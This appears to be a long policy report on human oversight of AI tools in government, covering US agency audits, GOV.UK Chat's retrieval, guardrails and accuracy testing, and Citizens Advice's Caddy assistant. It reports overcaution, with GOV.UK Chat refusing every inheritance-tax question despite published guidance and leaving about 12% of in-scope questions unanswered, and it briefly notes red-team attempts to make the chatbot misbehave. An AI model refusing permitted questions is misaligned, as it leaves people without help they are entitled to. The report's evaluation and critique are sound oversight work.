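American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact tools or stop using them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied and reported that some, including NASA, the Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

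Reclassifying a tool as not high-impact may be correct, for instance if staff find that nobody relies on its output. It is also the easiest way to comply, because the duties then no longer apply. An earlier FedScoop review of agencies' compliance plans found that they differed in how many steps they took to decide which uses were high-impact.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax looked at five AI uses at the IRS and found testing documents for only one, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). IRS managers said that staff had checked the data but had not made recording the checks a priority. That may be true, but without records, nobody outside the team can confirm it and new employees can't repeat the tests. The IRS promised that by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline, it would complete impact assessments for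 the high-impact tools it was already using.

The inspector general had said in June that the IRS needed a process for gauging the accuracy of the chat applications in its tax collection service (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*). *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) adds that the IRS's data on chatbot performance were too unreliable to show whether the applications worked well. This matters more than a missing form because an agency that can't measure a chatbot's accuracy can't tell whether its other checks work.

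Public lists of AI tools also have gaps. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 126 active AI uses in the IRS's inventory as of June 2025. Of these, 65 were exempt from public reporting because they were too sensitive or were still research. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also lets agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. A reader may then learn that a department has bought an office assistant but not that its caseworkers use it to summarise files.

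The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency, which backs loans to small firms, still needed an AI governance board and a generative AI strategy, and had to classify its high-impact AI uses better (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). OMB had told large agencies to convene such boards by July 2025, more than a year earlier.

Reviewers disagree about the Department of Homeland Security's AI disclosures. GAO found in February 2026 that the department's inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the government's minimal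 transparency standards. The conclusions differ partly because GAO checked whether the required fields were present, and a completed field can still contain little information. EconoTimes notes that the entries give few details about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform.

In March 2025, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained about slow progress on transparency records. Departments had published only 33 by January 2025.

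These audits mostly check whether an agency has the right documents and committees. They don't estimate how many errors remain after review, so an agency could pass all of them while its reviewers missed half of the tool's mistakes, or fail on paperwork even though its staff checked carefully.

Staff cuts may make it harder for agencies to carry out the human review the rules require. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). One official's remark doesn't establish how common the problem is, but an agency that adopts AI because it is short of staff is likely to be short of reviewers too.

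### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks the rules themselves are flawed, not just agencies' compliance with them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. Most of his examples concern tools that score or rank people, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but much of the argument also applies to generated text.

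Green first argues that people are generally bad at the job these policies give them. He cites experiments in which people struggled to judge when an algorithm was wrong and sometimes made its results worse by overriding it. If he is right, adding a reviewer does not make a flawed tool safe.

He then argues that the requirement can do harm. A promise of human oversight reassures politicians and the public, so an agency can more easily adopt a tool they would otherwise reject. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who approved the output, even if that employee had no realistic chance of spotting the error. The disclaimer about officer verification on Kémy Adé's refusal letter from Canada offered similar reassurance.

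Green proposes a system of institutional oversight. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. For a tool that drafts refusal letters, an agency might have to test officers on letters with known errors, under their normal time limits, and publish how many errors they missed.

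The strongest objection to Green's proposal is the record of the agencies that would have to carry it out. OMB's memo already contains a weaker version, with testing, an impact assessment, an independent reviewer and a published list of tools. Yet the IRS had no testing documents for four of the five uses its inspector general examined. An agency that treats human review as a formality may also treat a justification report as one.

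Green's proposal could also delay useful tools while leaving the existing service unexamined. Officials working without AI also misread files and give wrong advice, so a tool with imperfect review may still be an improvement. Even a reviewer who misses many errors can explain a decision to a citizen and reverse it.

This reply is a good argument against demanding near-perfect review before any launch, but it doesn't justify rules that don't require agencies to check whether review works. To claim that a tool with imperfect review is better than the old service, an agency needs error rates for both. OMB's rules already allow small pilots, and an agency could collect both rates in one if it saved the AI's drafts and checked a sample of the old service's work to the same standard.

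## How can a public chatbot be controlled when no official reads each answer?

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British tax, benefits, visas and other government business. Anyone with the GOV.UK app has been able to use it since spring 2026. As with New York's MyCity chatbot, no official sees an answer before the user does. In the human review entry of its published transparency record for the tool, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) names only the user as a reviewer. Users can see which pages an answer came from and are encouraged to check them.

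Officials therefore have to control the chatbot in advance, through its design and testing, or afterwards, by reading samples of conversations. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that builds the chatbot, does a lot of both. Its controls seem to work well against abuse and invented facts, but less well against answers that leave out a condition.

### One question's route through the system

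A parent who earns £99,000 might ask whether a £1,000 pay rise will affect their Tax-Free Childcare, a government top-up towards childcare costs. DSIT's record and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describe what happens to a question like this.

GDS does much of the work before the parent types anything. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and GDS uses their metadata (labels such as the type of document) to drop those that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. In October 2025 about 100,000 pages remained. Software splits these pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. Each passage keeps its headings, so a sentence about an income limit still appears with the name of its scheme. Amazon's Titan model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The index is updated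 whenever a department publishes or changes a page.

A pattern check rejects any incoming question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. A filter called a guardrail blocks inappropriate questions. A language model also routes the question by classifying what the user wants and choosing a response, which may be to return a greeting, decline to give advice, ask the user to clarify or look for an answer in the guidance. "Will I lose my childcare money?" is hard to route because it could be a question about the rules or a request for personal advice.

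If the router classifies the user's message as a question about the rules, the system turns it into numbers too and retrieves the passages with the closest meaning. A close match may still be out of date or the wrong type of document, so GDS reviewed all document types on GOV.UK and gave them weights, which the system uses to re-rank the results. This can move current guidance above, say, an old announcement about the same scheme.

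The system sends the best passages to Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, and tells it to use only those passages and cite the pages it draws on. If the passages cover only part of the question, Claude should answer that part and point to the nearest guidance. Before the parent sees the draft, a language model checks it for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. If the draft fails, the system withholds it.

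Because of that last check, GDS would have to redesign some of its guardrails before it could show answers word by word as the model writes them. Most chatbots do this to make the wait feel shorter. Answers take 10.7 seconds on average, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*.

This design makes the chatbot less likely to invent facts, but an omission can still get through every step. If retrieval finds the passage on who can claim but misses the one on the income limit, Claude can write an answer that follows its sources but leaves out the limit. The final guardrail may not flag the omission, because nothing in the draft looks wrong.

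The guardrails have a good record against abuse. In two public pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS reports that all of them failed. But the filters can also block ordinary users' questions. When Which?, a consumer organisation, asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the chatbot refused every time. The reason given in one refusal was that the drafted answer might be "unclear or misleading" or might count as professional advice. GOV.UK publishes the rules on gifts and exemptions, so the chatbot could probably have given a cautious partial answer.

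### How GDS tests the answers

GDS judges the chatbot on six criteria, and tries to make each change improve at least one of them without harming the others. For the childcare question, they would mean roughly the following:

| Criterion | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| **Groundedness** | Stays within the GOV.UK passages that the system retrieved |
| **Relevance and answer rate** | Deals with the pay rise, and doesn't decline a question the guidance covers |
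| **Factual accuracy** | Gives rules and figures that match GOV.UK |
| **Factual completeness** | Mentions the income limit |
| **Reliability** | Stays the same when another parent asks the same thing |
| **Reputational safety** | Contains nothing inappropriate or embarrassing to the government |

The team automates most of its routine testing. It keeps sets of questions paired with ideal answers, and when it changes the system, a language model scores the new answers against the ideal ones. One score is factual precision, the share of an answer's statements that are correct. Another is factual recall, the share of the necessary facts that the answer contains. The recall score can reveal a missing income limit, but only if the person who wrote the ideal answer included it. GDS has not published these test sets, so outsiders can't judge how hard they are.

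The Open Data Institute's public CitizenQuery test shows how this kind of scoring works and what it can miss. Majithia and colleagues scored seven of the 11 models on 7,355 of their questions and the other four, all ChatGPT models, on 500. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11, judged the replies, including its own. Precision is the share of claims in a reply that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, capped at 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low.

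This formula counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover, so a repetitive reply can score well while leaving facts out. Suppose the reference answer for the imaginary Winter Heating Grant has four facts: the £300 payment, the £20,000 income limit, the 31 January deadline and the exclusion of people in supported housing. A reply makes five claims, of which four restate the payment and the income limit in different ways and the fifth is unsupported. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/4, and the score is 0.89, although the reply mentions neither the deadline nor the exclusion. The researchers compared a sample of the pipeline's output with human judgements and found close agreement on whether claims were supported, but that doesn't show whether a reply covers all the facts.

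When the test was repeated with three example answers given to each model, six models became less wordy, and five of those six scored lower. Short answers suit a phone screen, but they may leave out facts that people need.

Even with the examples, the models declined to answer at most 1.6% of the questions, and some of their answers would have put off people with a valid claim. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that GPT-OSS-20B's answer on Guardian's Allowance made a second error by wrongly ruling out applicants who received other benefits for the child. GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of questions within its scope unanswered. Some of these are surely failures to find existing guidance, but GDS would rather give a partial answer, or none, than a misleading one.

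GDS also has people read real conversations. Reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the first pilot and 1,338 answers from the second, with help from content designers and subject experts. Red teams, including one from the government's AI Security Institute, also tested the system by trying to make it misbehave.

Expert reviewers can find mistakes in the source page, which groundedness scores can't detect. Canada has tested a similar service, AI Answers, in three trials (Government of Canada, 2025). While checking the service's answers, the employment department found that its own website had outdated instructions for submitting forms. A chatbot that repeated those instructions would have given a wrong answer, even though the answer was fully grounded in the source.

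Once the service is live, software monitors it and flags possible problems for a person to review, but by then the user has already read the answer. Which? reports that the government stores conversations separately from users' login identities. This is good for privacy, but it probably makes it hard to contact someone who received a bad answer.

Fixing an error after someone finds it can also be slow. GDS avoids patches for single questions because the chatbot covers so many pages, and looks for changes that improve answers generally. The Canadian team is more willing to add instructions for one topic, and did so within an hour when the government announced its budget in November 2025.

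### What 90% accuracy means

GDS recruited 10,136 users for its first pilot, on the web, and they asked 23,838 questions. It also ran 99 remote usability tests, with five timed tasks per participant. For the second pilot, GDS put the chatbot into a test version of the GOV.UK app, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the share of in-scope questions it answered reached 88%. GDS changed the models, the retrieval and the question handling along the way, so it's hard to tell which change helped most.

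GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the 10% that fail answer only part of the question, so they are probably incomplete rather than false. GDS's published results don't separate failures by seriousness, so an answer missing a phone number would count the same as one missing the income limit that decides whether someone qualifies.

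If the 90% refers only to questions the chatbot answered, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get a fully accurate answer, 9 get a faulty one and 12 get no answer.

Other governments define accuracy differently, so their figures don't show whose chatbot is better. Canada's second trial reported 95% accuracy, but only 80.5% of the answers were "golden", meaning fully correct and useful.

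A small Japanese trial shows that measured accuracy also depends on which cases an agency leaves out. In July 2026 the city of Miyoshi tested a voice AI that answered phone calls about sorting rubbish. The city's report, *ごみ分別案内 Voice AI 実証実験結果報告書* (2026), gives a correct-answer rate of 71.5%, or 93 of 130 calls. Reviewers had sampled 191 calls but excluded 61, 48 of them because the system didn't hold the information it needed. Those callers also went without an answer, and the 93 correct answers amount to less than half of the 191 calls sampled. Reviewers found unfounded statements in only 5 of the 175 calls they could check for them, so an agency that measured only hallucination would have thought the service was doing very well.

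User ratings are a poor substitute for checking answers. In GDS's survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but only 45 people responded. In Canada, measured accuracy rose from 94% in the first trial to 96.7% in the third, while positive feedback fell from 88% to 65%. The topics became more complex, so people may have been less pleased with correct answers.

The evidence that the chatbot saves time is also mixed. People in the pilots told GDS that it did. But according to DSIT's record, earlier research found it faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only "comparable" to the site's search. Users who follow the advice to check the answer must also read the source page, which a search might have found directly. The chatbot probably helps most when it brings together information from several pages, which users valued.

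### The childcare error and the comparison with human advisers

*The model is not the service* (2026), by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, recounts a bad answer from GOV.UK Chat that The Times reported when the chatbot officially launched in May 2026. Asked what would happen to Tax-Free Childcare if someone's income rose by £1,000 from £99,000, the chatbot replied that they would still be eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

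In fact, parents lose Tax-Free Childcare if they expect an adjusted net income of more than £100,000. A rise from £99,000 to exactly £100,000 stays within the limit, so the conclusion could have been correct. But adjusted net income includes income besides salary, such as savings interest, and leaves out some pension contributions. With £50 of interest, this parent would be over the limit. The parent needed to know about the limit, and the chatbot hadn't asked about other income.

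*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports similar faults in independent tests by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people on low incomes with tax. The chatbot handled a question about £5,000 of bank interest well. But it said that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax, although the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, which can be taxable. It also gave a confident "No" when someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. Repayment depends on total income, so the answer was wrong for anyone whose other income took them over the £35,000 threshold. The reply did go on to suggest checking this.

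Which? asked about tax on rental income and got a fairly good answer, but it left out that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

LITRG thought the chatbot was less than 90% accurate on tax, but its sample of a handful of questions was too small to establish an error rate. The results do suggest that leaving out conditions is a common fault in the answers, which fits GDS's own description of the chatbot's failures.

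Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's published results don't support this, because they compare the chatbot with consumer AI assistants, not human advisers. DSIT states in its record that there is "no comparable legacy process", yet it also expects the chatbot to take work from government helplines, where people already answer these questions.

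A fair test would put the same real questions to the chatbot and to helpline staff, and experts would score the answers without knowing which were the chatbot's. The staff would have to be free to ask follow-up questions, as they normally are. An adviser who asked the parent about other income could have avoided the childcare error. Bearing & Course Advisory points out that an adviser may also be able to look up the caller's details or pass a difficult case to a specialist.

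Murray may still be right. Advisers make mistakes too, particularly outside their own subject, and people often have to wait on the phone to reach one.

### How well users can check the answers

The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* terms (2025), which users must accept, make them responsible for checking the accuracy of answers. Users can follow a link to confirm what an answer says, but to find out what it omits, they have to read the whole linked page and recognise which condition applies to them.

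Some users see no need to check the chatbot's answers. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), reports that some users in earlier research thought answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. Others were confident they would spot any errors. GDS responded by explaining hallucination when people first open the chatbot and presenting it as a weakness of all generative AI.

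The app now shows three introductory screens, including one reminding people that AI can make mistakes. But the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) calls the risk of inaccuracy "small", although the tool fails its own accuracy standard in one answer out of ten. The warning would be more useful if it gave that figure and explained that answers may leave out exceptions.

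The warnings also affect who pays for a mistake. Which? explains that users who act on a wrong answer still owe the right amount of tax and may face a penalty. The tax authority, HMRC, can be bound by its own incorrect advice only in narrow circumstances, which include that relying on the advice was reasonable. Which? thinks an appeal based on a chatbot error is unlikely to succeed because the app repeatedly tells people to check.

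### What is known since the launch

The chatbot was added to the app without publicity on 26 March 2026. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), reports that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May. GDS reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot but gave no new accuracy score, and its August post on the app's design contains no update. If all 15,000 questions were within the chatbot's scope and it performed as it did in the pilot, it gave about 1,300 faulty answers in those seven weeks.

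DSIT hopes the chatbot will reduce phone calls. Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that DSIT believes the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries. During the soft launch it received about 300 questions a day. Even if each had replaced a call, the effect would have been tiny. Only about 1.4% of the app's 563,000 registered users had tried the chatbot by the week of the launch, though use may have grown a lot since then.

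GDS's posts on the launch and the app's design give no figures for calls avoided. Canada asked users in its second trial, and 11% of those who found an answer helpful said it had saved them a call. Such reports can't show whether the person phoned later anyway, perhaps because the answer was incomplete. Miyoshi concluded that it could not calculate any saving in staff time because it hadn't recorded how long staff spent on calls before the trial. British departments could avoid this problem by recording calls by topic now, before many more people start using the chatbot.

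### Who can change the answers

Even a chatbot that scores well in tests can change its answers overnight. President Trump launched America.gov, a US government site with an AI chatbot, on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted his false claim to have won the 2020 election. When asked about widespread voter fraud, it replied that official assessments had not found fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. The next day, it answered the same question by saying it did not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections. It still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

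The cause of the change is unclear. Officials may have wanted to stop the chatbot from contradicting the president. The team may have decided that a service for finding government information should avoid politics in general, which would be defensible. Or nobody may have changed anything, because a language model can route the same question differently on different days. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information.

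Unexplained changes also make it harder for outsiders to check a chatbot. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the doctor and journalist Céline Gounder reports that she asked it 37 questions and got both right and wrong answers (Gounder, 2026). If she repeated the test and got different answers, she couldn't tell whether officials had corrected mistakes, changed a policy or done nothing.

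A public change log would help. For each change to the model, instructions or filters, it could give the date, the reason, the official who approved it and the test scores before and after. Changes to source pages would also need a record, since they can alter an answer even when the chatbot itself hasn't changed.

GDS probably has much of this information, because it stores questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months. But DSIT's public record is little help to someone who wants to know why they got a particular answer after the launch. It is dated October 2025 and describes a four-week test for up to 2,000 people using the model Claude Sonnet 4. GDS has designed the chatbot so that it can switch to newer models, and each switch may change the answers. According to Which?, users can look back at their own conversations for only 90 days, and a tax penalty may arrive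 long after that. LITRG advises people to take screenshots.

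## What forms can staff review take, and how did Citizens Advice use it?

GOV.UK Chat's users read its answers before any official does. When an agency gives a tool to its staff instead, it can have someone check drafts before they reach the citizen, and it has to decide who checks, which drafts they read and how long they get. Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free help with benefits, debt and housing, started with one of the strictest arrangements, in which a supervisor had to approve every answer from its AI assistant, Caddy. Caddy now sends answers for human checks only "when needed", and the published results don't show whether that is safe.

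### Five ways to arrange the review

| Design | Who checks | What they see | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor approval** | A senior colleague, for every answer | The question, the draft and its sources | Supervisor time on every answer, and a wait for whoever asked |
| **Specialist screening** | An expert, before other staff get the output | The output and the original material | Scarce expert time, especially on long files |
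| **User sign-off** | The person who asked for the draft, who edits and signs it | The draft, its sources and usually the case itself | The user's own time, which rarely appears in any record |
| **Exception review** | A reviewer, for risky or uncertain outputs only | The flagged outputs | Little staff time, but errors without a flag go out unread |
| **Sampling audit** | An auditor, after use | A random share of outputs | Time for the sample, while errors have already reached people |

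These designs catch different errors, mainly because the reviewers know different things. With the imaginary Winter Heating Grant, an adviser might type that a client earns £18,000, ask whether he can claim, and get a draft answer of "yes". A supervisor who knows the scheme would notice if the draft used last year's amount, £250, but would probably approve the "yes", because nobody has mentioned that the client lives in supported housing. The adviser is on the phone with the client and could ask where he lives, but may not know that it matters.

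Specialist screening suits outputs that less expert staff will rely on heavily, and the Home Office used it when it piloted AI summaries of asylum interviews. Screening takes a lot of specialists' time, because they have to read the whole original to find what a summary leaves out. User sign-off is easy to set up because it needs no second person, but it makes the time spent checking hard to measure. A caseworker who spends six minutes correcting a letter probably won't record this as checking, and one who signs without reading will look efficient.

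Exception review saves time because staff check only the answers that software flags. Suppose an office gets 1,000 AI answers a week, 100 of them wrong, and each check takes three minutes. Checking every answer would take 50 hours, while checking 150 flagged answers would take seven and a half. But if only 60 of the wrong answers were flagged, the other 40 would go out unchecked.

The flags can come from a list of sensitive topics, from the user's own doubts or from software. Kalai and colleagues withheld an answer when two attempts by the same model disagreed, and an agency could send such answers to a person instead. This check would still miss any mistake the model made both times.

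An agency can estimate how many errors its flags miss by auditing a random sample of the unflagged answers. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to carry out manual reviews if automated processing falls below the level they have set as acceptable. Without such a sample, they will struggle to tell when that happens.

### How Caddy first worked

The Citizens Advice group that covers Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed Caddy with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team that builds AI tools. *Building Caddy* (2025), a Q&A published by SCVO, Scotland's membership body for charities, reports that the first prototype took about four weeks. The sturdier version took about a year, largely because people were volunteering roughly two days a week. Two centres in Greater Manchester used it first, according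 to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant*.

Before Caddy, a trainee adviser with a difficult case would message a supervisor, who worked out the legal issues and suggested what to do. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, which draws on a March 2025 webinar, explains that there were too few supervisors for the number of questions, so clients waited longer for help. Caddy was meant to do the research and drafting and leave the decision to the supervisor.

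Suppose a client's partner has moved out and she wants to know whether her council tax will fall. Her adviser types the question into the chat program the office already uses. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reviews the draft, adds any comments, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the adviser receives the answer and any comments, and explains the answer to the client in their own words.

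If a supervisor gives a draft a thumbs down, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments but not the draft, according to i.AI's user guide, *Introducing Caddy*. This is a good feature because errors in a rejected draft can't mislead a trainee.

At the SCVO session, someone asked whether the supervisor's role was an unnecessary step and staff training would be a better use of resources. Stuart Pearson, the group's head of innovation, called the role "a crucial safeguard". He also said Caddy fitted the accreditation rules for immigration advice because a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validated every response, so Caddy did not give advice itself.

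Macleod and Austin argue in *Seeing the System* that a check like this is meaningful only if reviewers see the sources and their dates, understand the system's limits, have the power to reject or escalate an answer, and leave a record that others can audit. (Austin works with the Citizens Advice group as well as at a university.) Caddy's supervisors had the links and a reject button. They probably knew little about the client beyond what the adviser had typed, and Stanford lists vague or incomplete questions among the causes of poor drafts.

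### What the trial measured

i.AI's summary, *Caddy*, describes a randomised trial in which 80% of drafts were good enough to go to advisers without revision. It took about four minutes to draft, approve and return an answer. Andreas Varotsis of i.AI, quoted in UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, reported that advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice. They were also one and a half times as likely to say that they could resolve the client's problem. The results came from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy.

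Stanford describes a pilot lasting four to six weeks in six offices, and doesn't mention randomisation. Both descriptions could be right, since a pilot can include a randomised trial. But these accounts leave out whether the advisers, calls or offices that got Caddy were randomly chosen, and how many advisers were in each group.

Those details matter because people in a control group may find ways to use the tool being tested. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), the team's evaluation lead describes some borrowing colleagues' laptops to do so. If that happened with Caddy, the trial would have understated its effect.

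The accounts also disagree about what got faster. Stanford reports that response times fell from 10 minutes to four, and calls this a 50% drop, although it is 60%. According to a Sky News report carried in Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. If an approved answer usually took four minutes to arrive, a call that included that wait could hardly last only four minutes. Perhaps advisers used Caddy in only some calls, or rang clients back. Someone may also have attached the four-minute figure to the wrong measure.

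The four-minute figure includes the wait for a supervisor, so it is more complete than a figure for drafting alone. However, it measures how long the adviser waited, and none of these accounts gives the time supervisors spent working, which can rise even as advisers' waits fall. For example, advisers might have 10 questions in a morning. Without Caddy, they work out seven for themselves and take three to a supervisor, who spends six minutes on each, or 18 minutes in all. With Caddy, every adviser gets a quicker answer, but all 10 drafts go to the supervisor, who spends two minutes on each, or 20 minutes in all.

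Nobody outside the project can tell whether this happened. Supervisors were in short supply, so their time was the most important thing to measure. Stanford lists supervisor bottlenecks among the pilot's drawbacks, which suggests that Caddy had not solved the shortage.

The same gap affects how ministers interpreted the results. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Sky News that HMRC has 100,000 conversations a day and asked people to imagine halving their length. If each conversation needed one AI answer and a supervisor spent two minutes approving it, the approvals would take about 3,300 hours a day, enough to occupy about 450 supervisors full time.

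Stanford treats the 80% approval rate as an accuracy rate, but approval only records what a supervisor thought of a draft, usually within about four minutes of the question. Supervisors may approve a draft that leaves out an exception, or revise a correct one because it is hard to follow. If they approved 800 of 1,000 drafts unchanged and 5% of those were wrong, 40 clients would have received bad advice, and the approval rate would still be 80%. To estimate how many approved answers were wrong, a second expert would have to check a sample of them without knowing the supervisor's verdict. None of these accounts mentions such a check.

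Caddy is not unusual in this. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in civil justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research, and mapped 45 tools in use or in development. Only seven had any public evaluation. Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether human oversight worked in practice, even though policy treats oversight as the main safeguard.

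The rise in advisers' confidence is also hard to interpret. In the trial, advisers with Caddy received answers that a supervisor had already approved, and most people would feel more confident in those. Because the trial tested the software and the supervisor together, it can't show how well Caddy works when an adviser uses it alone.

### From every answer to "when needed"

While supervisors still approved every answer, the team was already planning to relax that rule. Stanford reports that some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and that the team was exploring this for experienced staff. Pearson told the SCVO session that automation was planned for "consistently correct responses".

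The team also wanted to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's review, and that might later supply a chatbot for clients. An expert could check one answer carefully, and hundreds of advisers could then reuse it. But benefit rates usually change every April, so someone would have to keep rechecking the bank, and a mistake in it would reach everyone who asked the same question. The ICO similarly warns that reviewers' own mistakes can introduce errors into an AI system.

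i.AI's later page, *Building better frontline services*, describes the looser rule, under which Caddy "routes responses for human checks when needed". By then more than 40 local offices were using it, over 70 were on a waiting list, and the aim was to reach all 250. It is hard to date the change. i.AI archived the original chatbot's code in October 2025, according to its code page, *Caddy Chatbot*, so a newer version had probably replaced it by then, but this doesn't show when the review rule changed.

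Macleod and Austin describe an arrangement in which "supervisors review exceptions; advisers authorise outputs". Caddy has therefore moved from supervisor approval to a mixture of user sign-off and exception review. i.AI's page doesn't explain what triggers a check, which could be the software, a list of topics or the adviser. Macleod and Austin want the system's logs to record whether anyone requested supervision. This suggests that advisers decide at least some of the time, but a trainee who doesn't know that supported housing matters has no reason to request a check.

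The page cites the randomised trial and a 90% approval rating from advisers in support of Caddy. Supervisors checked the answers in the trial, so its results provide little evidence about answers that supervisors don't check. The 90% isn't evidence of an improvement on the earlier 80%, because the two figures measure different things. The 80% came from supervisors judging individual drafts, while the 90% came from advisers, who often ask Caddy a question because they don't know the answer.

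There is still a reasonable case for the change. Experienced advisers handled easy questions alone long before Caddy existed, and if supervisors almost always approved certain kinds of answer without revision, making clients wait for that approval did them little good. Citizens Advice may have the data to show this, because its dashboard tracked advisers' questions by subject and the original design produced a supervisor's decision on every draft. Publishing approval rates by subject would help, though they would have the same weakness as the 80% figure.

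A better test would compare the two rules directly. i.AI's evaluation lead suggests borrowing non-inferiority testing from medicine, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Caddy could send a random half of its low-risk answers to supervisors and let advisers approve the rest. Experts could then score both sets without knowing which was which. If 4% of answers were wrong with supervisor approval, ruling out a rise of two percentage points would take roughly 1,200 expert-checked answers in each group, by the usual statistical conventions. Checking all 2,400 at 10 minutes each would take 400 hours. That would be a lot for one local charity, but the whole network advised 2.8 million people in 2024, according to Stanford.

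The looser rule also raises the question of immigration advice again, because Pearson's explanation depended on a supervisor validating every response. If advisers can now approve immigration answers themselves, Citizens Advice presumably has to show that the advisers are working within its accreditation.

### Other places to put the check

Caddy needed supervisors because the person asking was often a trainee, but in a three-month experiment at England's Department for Education, the users were themselves the experts. They belonged to a central team that writes guidance on delivering policy and spends much of its time answering regional officers' questions about it. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), by dxw, the digital agency that worked on the project, describes an assistant that found the relevant guidance and linked to specific sections so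 that the expert could decide what to reply. The experts first commented on its answers to old questions, then used an improved version on new questions for two weeks and kept a diary.

The assistant was most useful when the answer was in long documentation about a single subject. It saved no time on simple questions that staff could answer from memory, and it could not handle questions that depended on local circumstances. Its answers also seemed to get worse when the guidance covered many parts of a complicated subject. dxw concluded that users need to be able to recognise inaccurate answers, which is difficult for a trainee.

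dxw describes the saving as the time an expert would otherwise have spent combing through the guidance. Its account gives no figures for this, for the time spent reading the linked sections and rewording questions that the assistant misunderstood, or for how often the experts accepted a wrong answer. The design also leaves every question with the same small team, so it helps only if each reply really does get quicker.

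Consult, another i.AI tool, analyses responses to public consultations, and officials review its categories before it processes most of the responses. The Scottish Government used it for a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. AI News' *AI tool speeds up government feedback, experts urge caution* reports that the tool identified the main themes in replies from over 2,000 respondents to six questions. Officials then checked and refined the themes, and the AI sorted the individual replies into them.

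This check is quick, because officials read six lists of themes instead of up to about 12,000 replies. It also comes early enough to correct a badly drawn theme before it distorts the rest of the analysis. But officials who read only the lists can't see a concern that the AI has missed, or a reply that it later puts under the wrong theme. To find these, they would also need to read a random sample of the replies. One misplaced reply usually does less harm than a wrong answer about someone's benefits, but it can still matter, because consultations don't settle policy by counting replies, and an objection that ought to change a policy may appear in only one.

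UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* reports an estimate by DSIT, i.AI's parent department, that Consult could save officials about 75,000 days of analysis a year. That is 150 days for each of roughly 500 consultations, and the work costs about £20 million in staff time. The wording suggests that 75,000 days is all the time officials now spend on this analysis. If so, the estimate leaves no time for refining themes or checking how the AI sorted the replies, and the net saving would have to be smaller.

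## Do staff notice when the AI is wrong?

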